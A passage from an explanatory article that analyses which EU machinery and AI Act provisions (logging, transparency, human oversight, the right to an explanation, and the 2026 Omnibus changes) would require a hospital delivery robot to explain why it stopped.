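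This duty covers what the machine is about to do, so it doesn't clearly require an explanation of a stop that has already happened. A robot could comply at door D by announcing, "I'm going to wait here because I have no route to the ward." If the safety controller stopped it for a trolley, there would be no planned action to announce. The duty also concerns communication with operators, and a nurse who is only waiting for a box may not count as one.

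The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is also unclear which robots the clause covers. A robot that keeps learning on the ward would surely qualify. A VLA whose training ended before the hospital bought it is a harder case. A robot with a fixed task planner probably wouldn't qualify, so the duty may not cover the robots that could most easily give exact reasons.

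Unlike IEEE's definition of transparency, the clause doesn't mention honesty. An authority could reasonably argue that a robot that gives a false explanation hasn't communicated why it is acting, but the clause includes no test of accuracy.

The regulation also requires two kinds of log:

- All machines within its scope must be able to log data about an "intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. This log must cover five years after each upload.
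- Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep it for one year.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "intervention". In the rules on protecting machines against corruption, the word refers to someone tampering with or changing the software or hardware, but other rules use it for ordinary action by an operator. The first meaning seems more likely here, because the same clause deals with software versions. If so, a porter's cancellation of a delivery wouldn't count. The second log could cover a safety system's decision to stop for a person, but not a planner's failure to find a route. Both logs serve only to show a national authority, after it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. These clauses don't give the nurse or the hospital a right to read the logs.

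The rules on restarting normally require a person to restart a machine deliberately after a stop, but they allow a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this doesn't create a hazard. The robot should therefore tell the nurse whether it will drive off as soon as someone unlocks the door, especially if she is standing in its way.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Five of its articles are relevant here:

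- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically.
- Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and enough transparency for the deployer to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
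- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them.

These articles won't normally apply directly to the delivery robot. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. According to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

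In exchange, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act, but the Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry over Article 26, which covers a hospital's duties as a deployer, or Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation.

The new requirements will also cover only some of a robot's software. The Omnibus links safety components to preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and excludes systems that only assist users or add convenience. A learned program that detects people and stops the robot could qualify, but a language model that only answers the nurse's questions probably wouldn't, even though a wrong answer might send her towards a robot that is about to move.

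Some robots remain fully under the AI Act. If a robot's software has a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as triaging emergency patients, the duties in Articles 12 to 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that stayed in the Act's original system, such as medical devices and toys, the same duties apply from 2 August 2028. A model already on sale by the relevant date can generally remain on sale if its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

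Article 86 covers only systems on the list of high-risk uses. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify those systems, though not the article itself, so the right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. A late delivery is also unlikely to count as a decision that significantly affects the nurse. A patient who waited for hours because of a triage robot's ranking would have a much stronger claim, and the hospital would have to provide the explanation.

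### When an answer would be enough

A spoken or written answer to "Why did you stop?" would by itself satisfy few of the provisions that apply to a given robot.

| Provision | Would an answer satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| IEEE level 3 for users | Yes, if it is honest and explains the previous action |
| IEEE level 4 for investigators | No, the robot must log its reasons |
| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | Yes, if it tells the operator what the robot will do next and why |
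| Machinery Regulation, logs | No, the authority needs the recorded data |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | No, the system must record events and the deployer must keep the logs |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Partly, but the deployer also needs instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Partly, but people must also be able to intervene |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly, but the deployer must explain its own decision |

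At door D, the robot could meet both of the provisions marked "yes" with one reply: "I stopped because door D is locked and I'm two units short of the charge I need for the lift. I'm going to wait here until someone unlocks the door or charges me." A simple template could produce this reply. To show later that it was true, the hospital would still need the door record, the battery level and the planner's messages from the moment the robot stopped.
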